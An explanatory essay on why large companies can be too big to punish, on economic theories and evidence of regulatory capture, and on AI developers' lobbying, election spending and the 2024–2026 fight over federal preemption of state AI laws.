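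None of these counts gives the probability of punishment, because the government does not measure how much corporate crime there is. Lund and Sarin (2020), in *The Cost of Doing Business*, looked for indirect signs and found steep increases in consumer complaints, whistleblower tips and banks' reports of suspicious activity. These increases are only weak evidence of more crime, because people may have become more willing to report it.

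Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offenders were much larger than other convicted or settling companies, but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. A big company has more employees who might break the law, so we should expect some repeat offending. And a fine deters if it is large compared with the gain from the crime, whatever the company's size. Still, we would expect this pattern if prosecutors hesitate to impose penalties large enough to hurt a very big company.

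Shirley compared public companies that signed agreements between 2003 and 2018 with those that pleaded guilty. Companies with agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution, but more likely to break federal, state or local regulations. The reforms required by the agreements may have prevented serious crimes, or prosecutors who were reluctant to convict a company once may have been reluctant to charge it again. Shirley cites work by Gallo and colleagues which found that companies committed fewer violations while an outside monitor was present and more after the monitor left.

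### Do convictions really destroy companies?

The case for leniency depends on punishment really causing the damage people fear. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction.

However, prosecutors chose which companies to convict and may have spared those most likely to collapse. Andersen was a partnership and fell outside the sample. Its business depended on clients trusting its signature, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to an oil company. Samuel Buell, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, describes Andersen as "already gravely wounded" by the Enron scandal and notes that BP and Siemens survived being branded criminals.

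An essential company can survive a conviction and do more harm afterwards, as the Californian utility PG&E did. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. According to Lund and Sarin, a jury convicted the company in 2016, and the court imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years' probation. Less than two years later its power lines started a fire that killed 86 people. Facing an estimated $30 billion in liabilities, PG&E sought bankruptcy protection. The criminal fine was one ten-thousandth of that sum, so fear of collateral damage hardly explains its size.

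Markoff's evidence suggests that prosecutors should not take a company's warnings of disaster at face value. But an enforcer who believes a warning will back down whether or not it is true. The company knows this, and it also knows far more than the enforcer about what a conviction would do to its business. Someone without a stake in the outcome should therefore estimate the damage before there is a case to settle.

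### Making the threat believable

A resolution plan sets out how an organisation could close or change hands while its essential services continue. After the 2008 crisis, American law began to require such plans from large banks. In the factory's case, a plan to keep the town's heating on under a new operator might cut the damage from 1,000 to 200, and the enforcer would then need to prevent only two further acts of dumping to justify the closure. In the HSBC case, British regulators wanted every agency to have contingency plans before any guilty plea. Plans drawn up years earlier might have made a plea less risky. A plan that nobody has rehearsed may be of little help, particularly if it was written for a situation in which only one company is in trouble.

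Prosecutors could also punish the managers responsible, because an executive is easier to replace than a town's employer. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) argues that even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and suggests that senior managers may be better placed than shareholders to bear the cost. The published version of Lund and Sarin's article, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, likewise recommends penalties for guilty individuals and the executives who make their crimes possible. However, individual guilt is hard to prove because responsibility in a large company is spread among many people. Garrett counted 497 corporate agreements between 2001 and 2018, and prosecutors charged individuals alongside only 134 of them (27%). A 2015 policy of pursuing more individuals had no noticeable effect.

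An enforcer that will never collect more than 150 is in the same position as one whose fines are capped at 150. It can announce that penalty and raise the probability of detection to two-thirds, which makes the expected penalty 100, but it may still be unable to deter violations that bring larger gains.

Limits on size can prevent an organisation from becoming too big to fail, much as a ban on building would keep houses off the flood plain. They may sacrifice some of the efficiency of a large organisation, and they do not help when many small organisations get into trouble together. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government built the dams because there were many houses on the plain, though no single house was too big to fail. It would face the same pressure if fifty small banks made the same bad loans.

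Ready substitutes are often the better remedy, since a large company is easy to punish if its customers can switch quickly. The enforcer can make switching easier by requiring companies to use common formats and let customers take their data with them. However, competitors need spare capacity to take on those customers, and they have little reason to pay for capacity they may never use. For heating or electricity, where a second network would be wasteful, a resolution plan is more practical.

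### Are AI developers becoming too big to punish?

OpenAI's finances already affect other companies. Mukunda (2026), in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, cites leaked accounts showing an operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, alongside commitments to buy $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. Shares in Oracle, which is building much of that capacity, had their worst week since 2001 because investors feared its main customer might not pay. A penalty that pushed OpenAI into default could therefore hurt suppliers and lenders who had broken no rule.

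The debate over public support began in late 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government rescue and quickly withdrew the idea. Chief executive Sam Altman said the government should not bail companies out. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that the company was also asking the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. Although a loan guarantee is not a bailout, it exposes the state to losses if the borrower fails.

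In 2026, Altman offered the government 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's last valuation, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies for the public. Mukunda objects that the government would then both regulate the company and profit from its success. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and about $43 billion on a 50% stake. Sanders's bill would at least give the government voting rights and board seats, which it could use to prevent some violations from inside the company.

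Both left and right oppose rescuing AI companies. On the left, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse a bailout, and *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) urges policymakers to prepare their refusal now. On the right, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) argues that government stakes in them would concentrate power in Washington. This opposition makes a rescue politically harder, but the bank rescues of 2008 went ahead despite being unpopular.

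Whether governments and businesses could do without a particular model depends on how quickly they can switch to another. Suppose 1,000 organisations each lose 0.1 for every day without it. If switching takes ten days, they lose 1,000 in total, the same as the loss from closing the factory. If it takes one day, they lose 100. A company that uses a model to draft emails can probably change supplier in an afternoon. A hospital or tax office that has built agents around one model's behaviour would have to test the replacement first, and might have to retrain its staff.

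An AI developer's service is easier to keep running than a bank's, because a model is a file that another company with enough computing power could run if the developer went bankrupt or lost its licence. A resolution plan could name that company in advance and give it access to the weights and the necessary staff. This protects customers when the developer has misbehaved but the model is safe. It doesn't help when the model itself is dangerous, because the enforcer then needs customers to stop using it. They would have to go back to an older version or switch to a competitor's model.

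The European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market will be more credible if important users have an alternative they have already tried. Regulators could require hospitals, banks and government departments to run on a second supplier's model for a day each year and report what broke. The second supplier should not share the first one's faults, because if every leading developer has skipped the same safety test, the Commission may be able to withdraw one model but not all of them.

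## How regulated parties win over regulators and legislators

When an enforcer backs down, the rule remains in force and a braver successor could still apply it. A company gets more lasting relief by persuading the legislature to change the rule. In the factory example, a law permitting dumping would cut the penalty from 400 to zero. The legislature could help the company almost as much, and less visibly, by cutting the inspection budget enough to halve the probability of detection. Dumping would then be profitable even though it was still illegal.

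Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads regulation to serve that industry at the public's expense. It does not require bribery, because companies can often legally hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns and offer jobs to former officials.

### Why ten firms can beat a million people

Suppose a rule requires ten factories to treat their waste, which costs each of them $100,000. A campaign to weaken the rule would cost $500,000, or $50,000 per factory, and save the factories $1 million in total, or $100,000 each. The extra pollution would do $2 million of harm to a million people, or $2 each. Finding out about the proposal would take more than $2 worth of a citizen's time.

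The citizens could match the factories' spending, since 50 cents from each would raise $500,000. But one person's 50 cents makes no difference to the result, and anyone who keeps the money still enjoys a clean river if the others pay. Economists call this free riding. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that it is worse in large groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit.

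Free riding can also stop the factories from campaigning against the rule. Imagine that each 50 spent on the campaign raises its chance of success by ten percentage points. That increase is worth 100 to the ten factories together but only 10 to the one that pays, so none of them pays and the rule stays in place. But if one factory were much larger than the rest and stood to save 600 of the 1,000, it would gain 60 from every 50 it spent, so it would fund the whole campaign and the others would benefit for free.

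Factories of equal size need a way to commit each other to paying for lobbying. They could agree that each will pay 50 only if all ten do. A single refusal would then end the agreement, so signing is worth 50 to each factory. A trade association could also sell its members something useful, such as legal advice, and pay for lobbying out of the fees. Someone assessing the risk of capture should therefore ask how many firms the rule affects, whether one of them dominates, and whether they already have an association.

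### Regulation as something an industry buys

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) applies to politics the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers. Stigler took this idea from Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on economics and politics. In Stigler's account, an industry gets favourable rules from a political party in exchange for votes and resources such as donations or campaign workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will find all ten working to elect a replacement, while the voters she protected hardly notice.

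Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People have associated him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their essay on it.

Stigler explained why an industry might prefer a rule to cash. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with anyone who opened a new refinery. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

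Stigler's best statistical evidence concerns lorries, which in the early 1930s were taking business from the railways. Every American state limited their size and weight. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where farms had many lorries, where rail journeys were long (lorries competed mainly on short trips) and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The railways apparently had influence, but so did farmers, so the limits look more like a compromise between several interests than an industry writing its own rules.

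### Why capture is usually partial

In 1976 Sam Peltzman proposed a general theory of regulation in which a politician needs support from consumers as well as from the industry, so she gives the industry less than it wants. In his main example, she sets a price between the competitive price and the monopoly price. A small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces the industry's profit but still pleases consumers, so she always gains support by making it.

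The same reasoning applies to the ten factories if the legislature can weaken the rule by degrees. Let *w* be the share of waste that the rule allows them to leave untreated. The factories save 1,000(2w − w²), because they stop the most expensive treatment first. The public suffers harm of 2,000w², because the river can absorb a little waste but not a lot. At w = 1 the totals are 1,000 and 2,000, as before. If a unit of savings for the well-organised factories brings the politician four times as much support as a unit of public harm costs her, her support is

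4 × 1,000(2w − w²) − 2,000w²

This is highest at w = 2/3. The factories then get 889 of the 1,000 they wanted, and the public suffers 889 of a possible 2,000.

Peltzman's model leaves open what the support consists of. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled it as money in *Protection for Sale* (1994), an article about tariffs. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under every possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

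C + a × W

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of society and *a* is the weight the government gives to welfare.

In the factory example, W is the factories' savings minus the public's harm. Without contributions, the government would choose w = 1/3, where W is 333. If only the factories organise and *a* is one-third, they can move the government to w = 2/3, where W is zero. They must pay it 333 ÷ 3 = 111 to compensate for the lost welfare, but the change saves them an extra 333. Modest contributions can therefore buy a large change in policy, particularly from a government that cares little about welfare. If the people downstream also organised and made offers, the policy would return to w = 1/3, although both sides would still have to pay.

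### Regulators who hide what they know

In these models everyone knows what the rule will do, but Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) considers a regulator who knows more about the industry than the legislature does and can withhold that information.

A town might pay a private plant to treat its waste. The town can see what the plant spends, but not whether low spending comes from hard work or from a plant that was always cheap to run. An inspector can find out. If the town pays a fixed price of 100 and the plant naturally costs 60 to run, the plant keeps 40 without any effort. The town would cut the price to 60 if it knew, so the plant would be willing to give the inspector favours worth up to 40 for her silence.

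The town could offer the inspector more than 40 for the truth, or make the secret less valuable. If the town pays the plant's actual costs plus half of any saving below 100, the cheap plant receives 80 and keeps 20, so it will pay at most 20 for silence. Economists call this a low-powered incentive, because the plant keeps less of what it saves. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture leads to weaker incentives, and more generally to rules that reduce what interest groups have at stake.

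They also argue, in their working paper's summary, that an interest group has more influence when it gains from keeping the legislature ignorant, and that its power does not depend simply on its willingness to pay. This favors polluters over people downstream, who usually want the facts published.

### Access and future jobs

Many former officials become lobbyists, and their clients may be paying for what they know or for whom they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying former congressional staff who had become lobbyists before their old boss left office. When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact but still knows as much about Congress.

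The study used the revenue that lobbying firms reported every six months between 1998 and 2008 to compare lobbyists who lost a political contact with those whose contacts stayed. It allowed for each lobbyist's usual revenue and for changes in the fortunes of each party and chamber. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists connected to that senator fell by 24% as a result, or about $182,000 a year at the median. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and it was still down by about 20% three years later. The loss was 36% if the senator sat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes. The departure of politicians who sat on none of the main budget committees had no measurable effect.

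This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but only indirect evidence that access changes policy, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues did not measure what the clients got for their money.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million American patent applications to the examiner who decided each one, and then to the law firms that later hired some of the examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that went on to hire them. This difference holds when the same examiner deals with different firms, so it doesn't arise just because lenient examiners leave for law firms.

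Patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find a job, and a liking for one particular firm would not explain this. They favoured firms near their old university too, while examiners who stayed at the Patent Office did not. The leniency towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had approved weaker inventions. The office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not have produced this pattern by picking easy cases from their favourite firms.

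*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found little sign of capture at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It covered 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If they had been trying to please future employers, they would probably have won smaller damages, referred fewer cases for criminal prosecution and charged fewer chief executives.

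Overall, the lawyers who left the SEC had been at least as tough as those who stayed. Those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than average on all three measures. Joining a firm in the top quarter for SEC work, rather than one with a middling amount, was associated with 28% higher damages in a lawyer's earlier SEC cases. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many SEC alumni showed some signs of leniency, but only on some measures.

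The two results are compatible if employers want different things. A firm that defends clients against the SEC may want a formidable litigator, and a lawyer can show her skill by winning large penalties, whereas a patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications may only annoy it. The studies also differ because Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for favours to a particular future employer, while deHaan and colleagues measured how tough lawyers were on average. DeHaan and colleagues also could not see investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

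### Information and shared outlook

An industry can influence an honest regulator who wants neither money nor a new job. In the original example, a strict rule prevents 2,000 of harm and costs the factories 1,000. If the regulator has no engineers, she may have to ask the factories what treatment costs. If each claims 210 instead of 100, the rule appears to cost 2,100, and a conscientious regulator will drop it. Regulators of AI face the same problem, because developers know much more about their models than most agencies do.

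Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does because they have the same training, friends and career expectations. Scholars call this cultural capture. An article in ProMarket points to the lack of movement between the SEC's Enforcement Division and law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. It identified no attorney working in the division in 2015 who had since left for traditional work of that kind, and none of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had come from such a firm.

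If most of an enforcer's colleagues and future colleagues defend companies, she may find their arguments more natural than those of shareholders. But the pattern could also reflect pay or whom the firms that represent shareholders choose to hire. No one has measured the effect of a shared outlook as precisely as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured the value to lobbyists of a connection to a senator.

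### How to tell whether an agency is captured

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people allege capture far too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define it as regulation that repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove capture under this definition, one has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry deliberately caused this. A review, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, observes that this is a high barrier.

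Deciding what is in the public interest is the hardest part of identifying capture. Engstrom (2013) notes that the usual definition requires a view of the public interest and a difficult judgement about what would have happened without capture. Someone who thinks that no waste should enter the river will see capture in any rule that permits some. In the example, though, society does best when the factories leave a third of their waste untreated, because treating it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

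The patent study shows how demanding the definition is. Similar applications should get similar treatment, and examiners favoured firms that later hired them, so the evidence on the first two points is good. But Tabakovic and Wollmann say their results do not imply explicit agreements, and a social norm could have the same effect. They count special treatment as capture if an examiner gives it because she wants a job. Carpenter and Moss would also need evidence that the law firms had set out to influence her. Tabakovic and Wollmann's broader definition is probably more useful to a designer, who has to fix the incentive whether or not anyone planned it.

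Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, where regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where it does net harm. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. The compromise at w = 2/3 is an example of weak capture. With no rule, the factories would save 1,000 and do 2,000 of harm, a net loss of 1,000. Under the compromise, their savings equal the harm, so the rule is still worth having, and abolishing it because the industry influenced it would give the industry everything it had asked for.

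### When an industry supports its own regulation

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, which makes many observers suspicious. But a factory that already treats its waste loses nothing under a rule that requires treatment, and gains if the rule raises its competitors' costs. Whatever the factory's motives, the rule makes the local river cleaner. Companies may also want one national rule instead of many local ones, or a rule that reassures nervous customers.

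Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If paperwork costs every firm 100, that is 1% of revenue for a firm with sales of 10,000 but 20% for one with sales of 500. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the expensive banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis led many small banks to close. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

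The details of a rule are better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters. The railways' support for weight limits on lorries proves little, because the limits also protected roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, which made it a competitor to the railway. The number of stations a lorry serves has nothing to do with how much it damages the road. When a provision helps an industry and has no plausible public purpose, there is good reason to investigate who proposed it.

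### Choosing a safeguard

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to weaken the incentive. This helps when an inspector's silence is worth a lot of money, but it can also discourage worthwhile savings. Suppose the plant could cut its costs from 100 to 60, but would need to gain at least 30 to make the effort worthwhile. Under a fixed price it would keep the whole saving of 40 and make the effort. If it kept only half, or 20, it wouldn't. A town with a reliable inspector should therefore prefer the fixed price.

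A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for some time after they leave government. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think it could make lobbying much less attractive to congressional staff, because a contact loses its value when the politician leaves office. If a senator has four years left and the contact is worth $182,000 a year, a one-year ban removes a quarter of its value. But the ban must cover the work that clients pay for. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined a law firm, for a year he could not appear before the agency on behalf of the firm's clients. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, published by the watchdog group POGO, pointed out that he might still advise them behind the scenes.

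Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans may also deter talented graduates from becoming patent examiners, because they could not later take the jobs that suit them best. They add that the hope of such a job may make examiners work harder. The Patent Office might do better to hide the law firm's name, which now appears on the cover sheet of each letter, from the examiner. This would not work if the examiner and the firm had to discuss the application in person.

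A uniform ban on officials moving to industry would also block many harmless moves. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies had worked in government, but only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector. It recommends different limits for different agencies and jobs. A strict ban makes the most sense for officials who decide individual cases involving likely future employers.

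A regulator can use independent expertise to counter an industry's control of information. It could employ engineers to measure treatment costs at a few factories, which would expose the claim of 210. The engineers would need secure funding, because an industry that dislikes their findings can lobby the legislature to cut the agency's budget. The Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture*, an account of a non-profit's work with academics and policymakers, mentions an agency with an autonomous budget, an advisory board responsible for consumer protection and annual reports to Congress. The reports are an important check, because an autonomous budget also makes an agency harder for voters to control.

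The government can also pay someone to argue the other side. Stigler found that people in licensed occupations were less likely to be employed by businesses, which have a reason to oppose licensing, than people in unlicensed ones. In one of his samples, vets were the only licensed occupation with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later. These comparisons are crude, but they suggest that organised opposition hinders licensing. In the Grossman and Helpman example, an advocate for the people downstream could bring the policy back to w = 1/3 if she had enough money to make credible offers. In practice, a public advocate would have to rely on evidence and publicity. The industry will try to influence who gets the job, so it would be safer to let consumer groups choose her than to let the agency she has to challenge do it.

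A detailed law leaves a captured agency less room to do favours. If the statute fixes the limit on waste and the penalty of 400, an inspector's superiors cannot quietly reduce either. But the industry can then concentrate its lobbying on the legislature, and a concession written into a statute is harder to undo than an agency's decision. Fixed rules also become outdated where technology changes quickly. They suit hazards that inspectors can measure and that change slowly, such as lead in drinking water. For newer hazards, the legislature could let the agency adjust the limit but require it to publish its evidence and a record of every meeting with the industry, so that opponents can challenge a change before it takes effect.

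## Industry influence on AI rules, 2024 to 2026

Most rules for advanced AI are still drafts or only a few years old, so companies have fewer inspectors than legislators to influence. A rule's shift away from its stated public purpose counts as capture only if the industry caused it, and evidence of that is scarce.

### What experts said in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 expert interviews from January and February 2024. The experts, mostly in the United States, included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of those invited worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

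The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts picked agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the funding of academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, for example by warning that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China. Advocacy includes private meetings and dinners. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have the best figures.

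Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed the outcome Stigler would have expected, in which companies use rules to hold back competitors. One of the three thought such barriers would not matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

Most of the experts interviewed also said that American AI policy was not captured at the time. They disagreed on what the public interest was and named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation or legal certainty, which can conflict with that goal.

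Interviews can uncover things that leave no public record, such as a politician's feeling that refusing to meet a lobbyist would be a snub. But "15 of 17" is a count of opinions in a small group recruited partly through referrals, and the list may have influenced their answers. The finding on donations is also out of date. Only four experts thought donations were already important, but two years later AI donors were among the biggest spenders in an American election.

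One of the experts' stories shows how hard it is to establish cause. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Hiring the aide may have gained Microsoft the extra seat, but it is one of the largest companies in the industry and might have had two seats anyway.

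### Counting influence in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection of articles the researchers had shared with each other. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

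Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The researchers had selected articles about regulation and attempts to influence it, so the Reuters sample is a better guide to ordinary coverage. Most meetings with lobbyists never make the news, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that lobbying is rare.

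Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels when one of them found the evidence too weak. This made the labelling more careful, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues' list of capture mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking or misreading privacy and copyright laws, though a company can break these laws without influencing anyone who makes or enforces them. Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes.

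Interviews and news coverage cannot establish whether lobbying changed a bill, because companies lobby hardest when they have most to lose. Suppose an industry lobbies against ten strict bills and legislators weaken six of them, while it ignores ten mild bills and legislators weaken one. The difference could be due to lobbying, or to the strict bills having more opponents to begin with. Better evidence would come from an event that changed a company's influence for reasons unrelated to the bill, such as the senators' departures studied by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues. Successive drafts and emails can also help, if they show that a company proposed particular wording and a legislator then adopted it.

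### Spending on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives lower figures from the companies' filings, totaling $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. It attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method, so the totals are approximate.

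Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, close to their usual levels. Over the same six months, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. The older companies also lobby on many issues besides AI.

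The filings show what companies discussed, but usually not which side they took. According to Infobae, Anthropic listed child safety, export controls and a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, frameworks for safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Depending on its wording, such protection could let developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw or coordinate in ways that harm customers. A spending total does not show that wording.

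### Developers on opposite sides of an election

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

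After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with what Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim would be closer to the truth if personal donations were included. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. But it is unclear how much of that was related to AI.

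The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC figures, reports that a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost by 35% to 39%, which opponents of regulation could claim as a victory even though more was spent supporting him than opposing him.

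Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates and 41 of them won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without help, so the difference doesn't show that it spent its money better. Winners also don't always do what donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

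Donors can also face pressure from within their own companies. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, which makes it riskier for politicians to be seen helping the industry.

The election looks a little like Grossman and Helpman's case of two opposing lobbies, whose offers largely cancel out, but Anthropic should not be treated as a representative of the public. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors bear the same cost. Another thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first, and either motive would lead to the same donation.

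Opponents of regulation also have an advantage because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won 56 seats, so even a united party would need four Republicans.

### Attempts to override state laws

American states have passed many AI laws, while Congress has passed no comprehensive one. Technology companies have asked for a single national standard, which could either replace state laws or set a minimum, called a "floor", that states can exceed. Suppose one state keeps the factory's penalty of 400, another state has no rule, and Congress passes a law with a penalty of 200. If the federal law replaces all state laws, the expected penalty in the first state falls from 160 to 80, and the factory there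 starts dumping. If the federal law is a floor, the first state keeps its expected penalty of 160 and the second gains one of 80.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has argued that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

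The first attempt to override state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already overridden.

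None of these steps is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Still, a state may drop a law to keep its broadband money or avoid a lawsuit, even if the state would have won in court.

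Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Lawmakers from 42 states, 203 in total, signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published a summary that replaced this ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed.

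The debate was still open in early December. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said the aim was a "harmonized national approach" and that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small companies. A federal floor would not fully meet that concern, because companies would still have to follow the stricter states' rules. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the floor when it requires more testing but less reporting.

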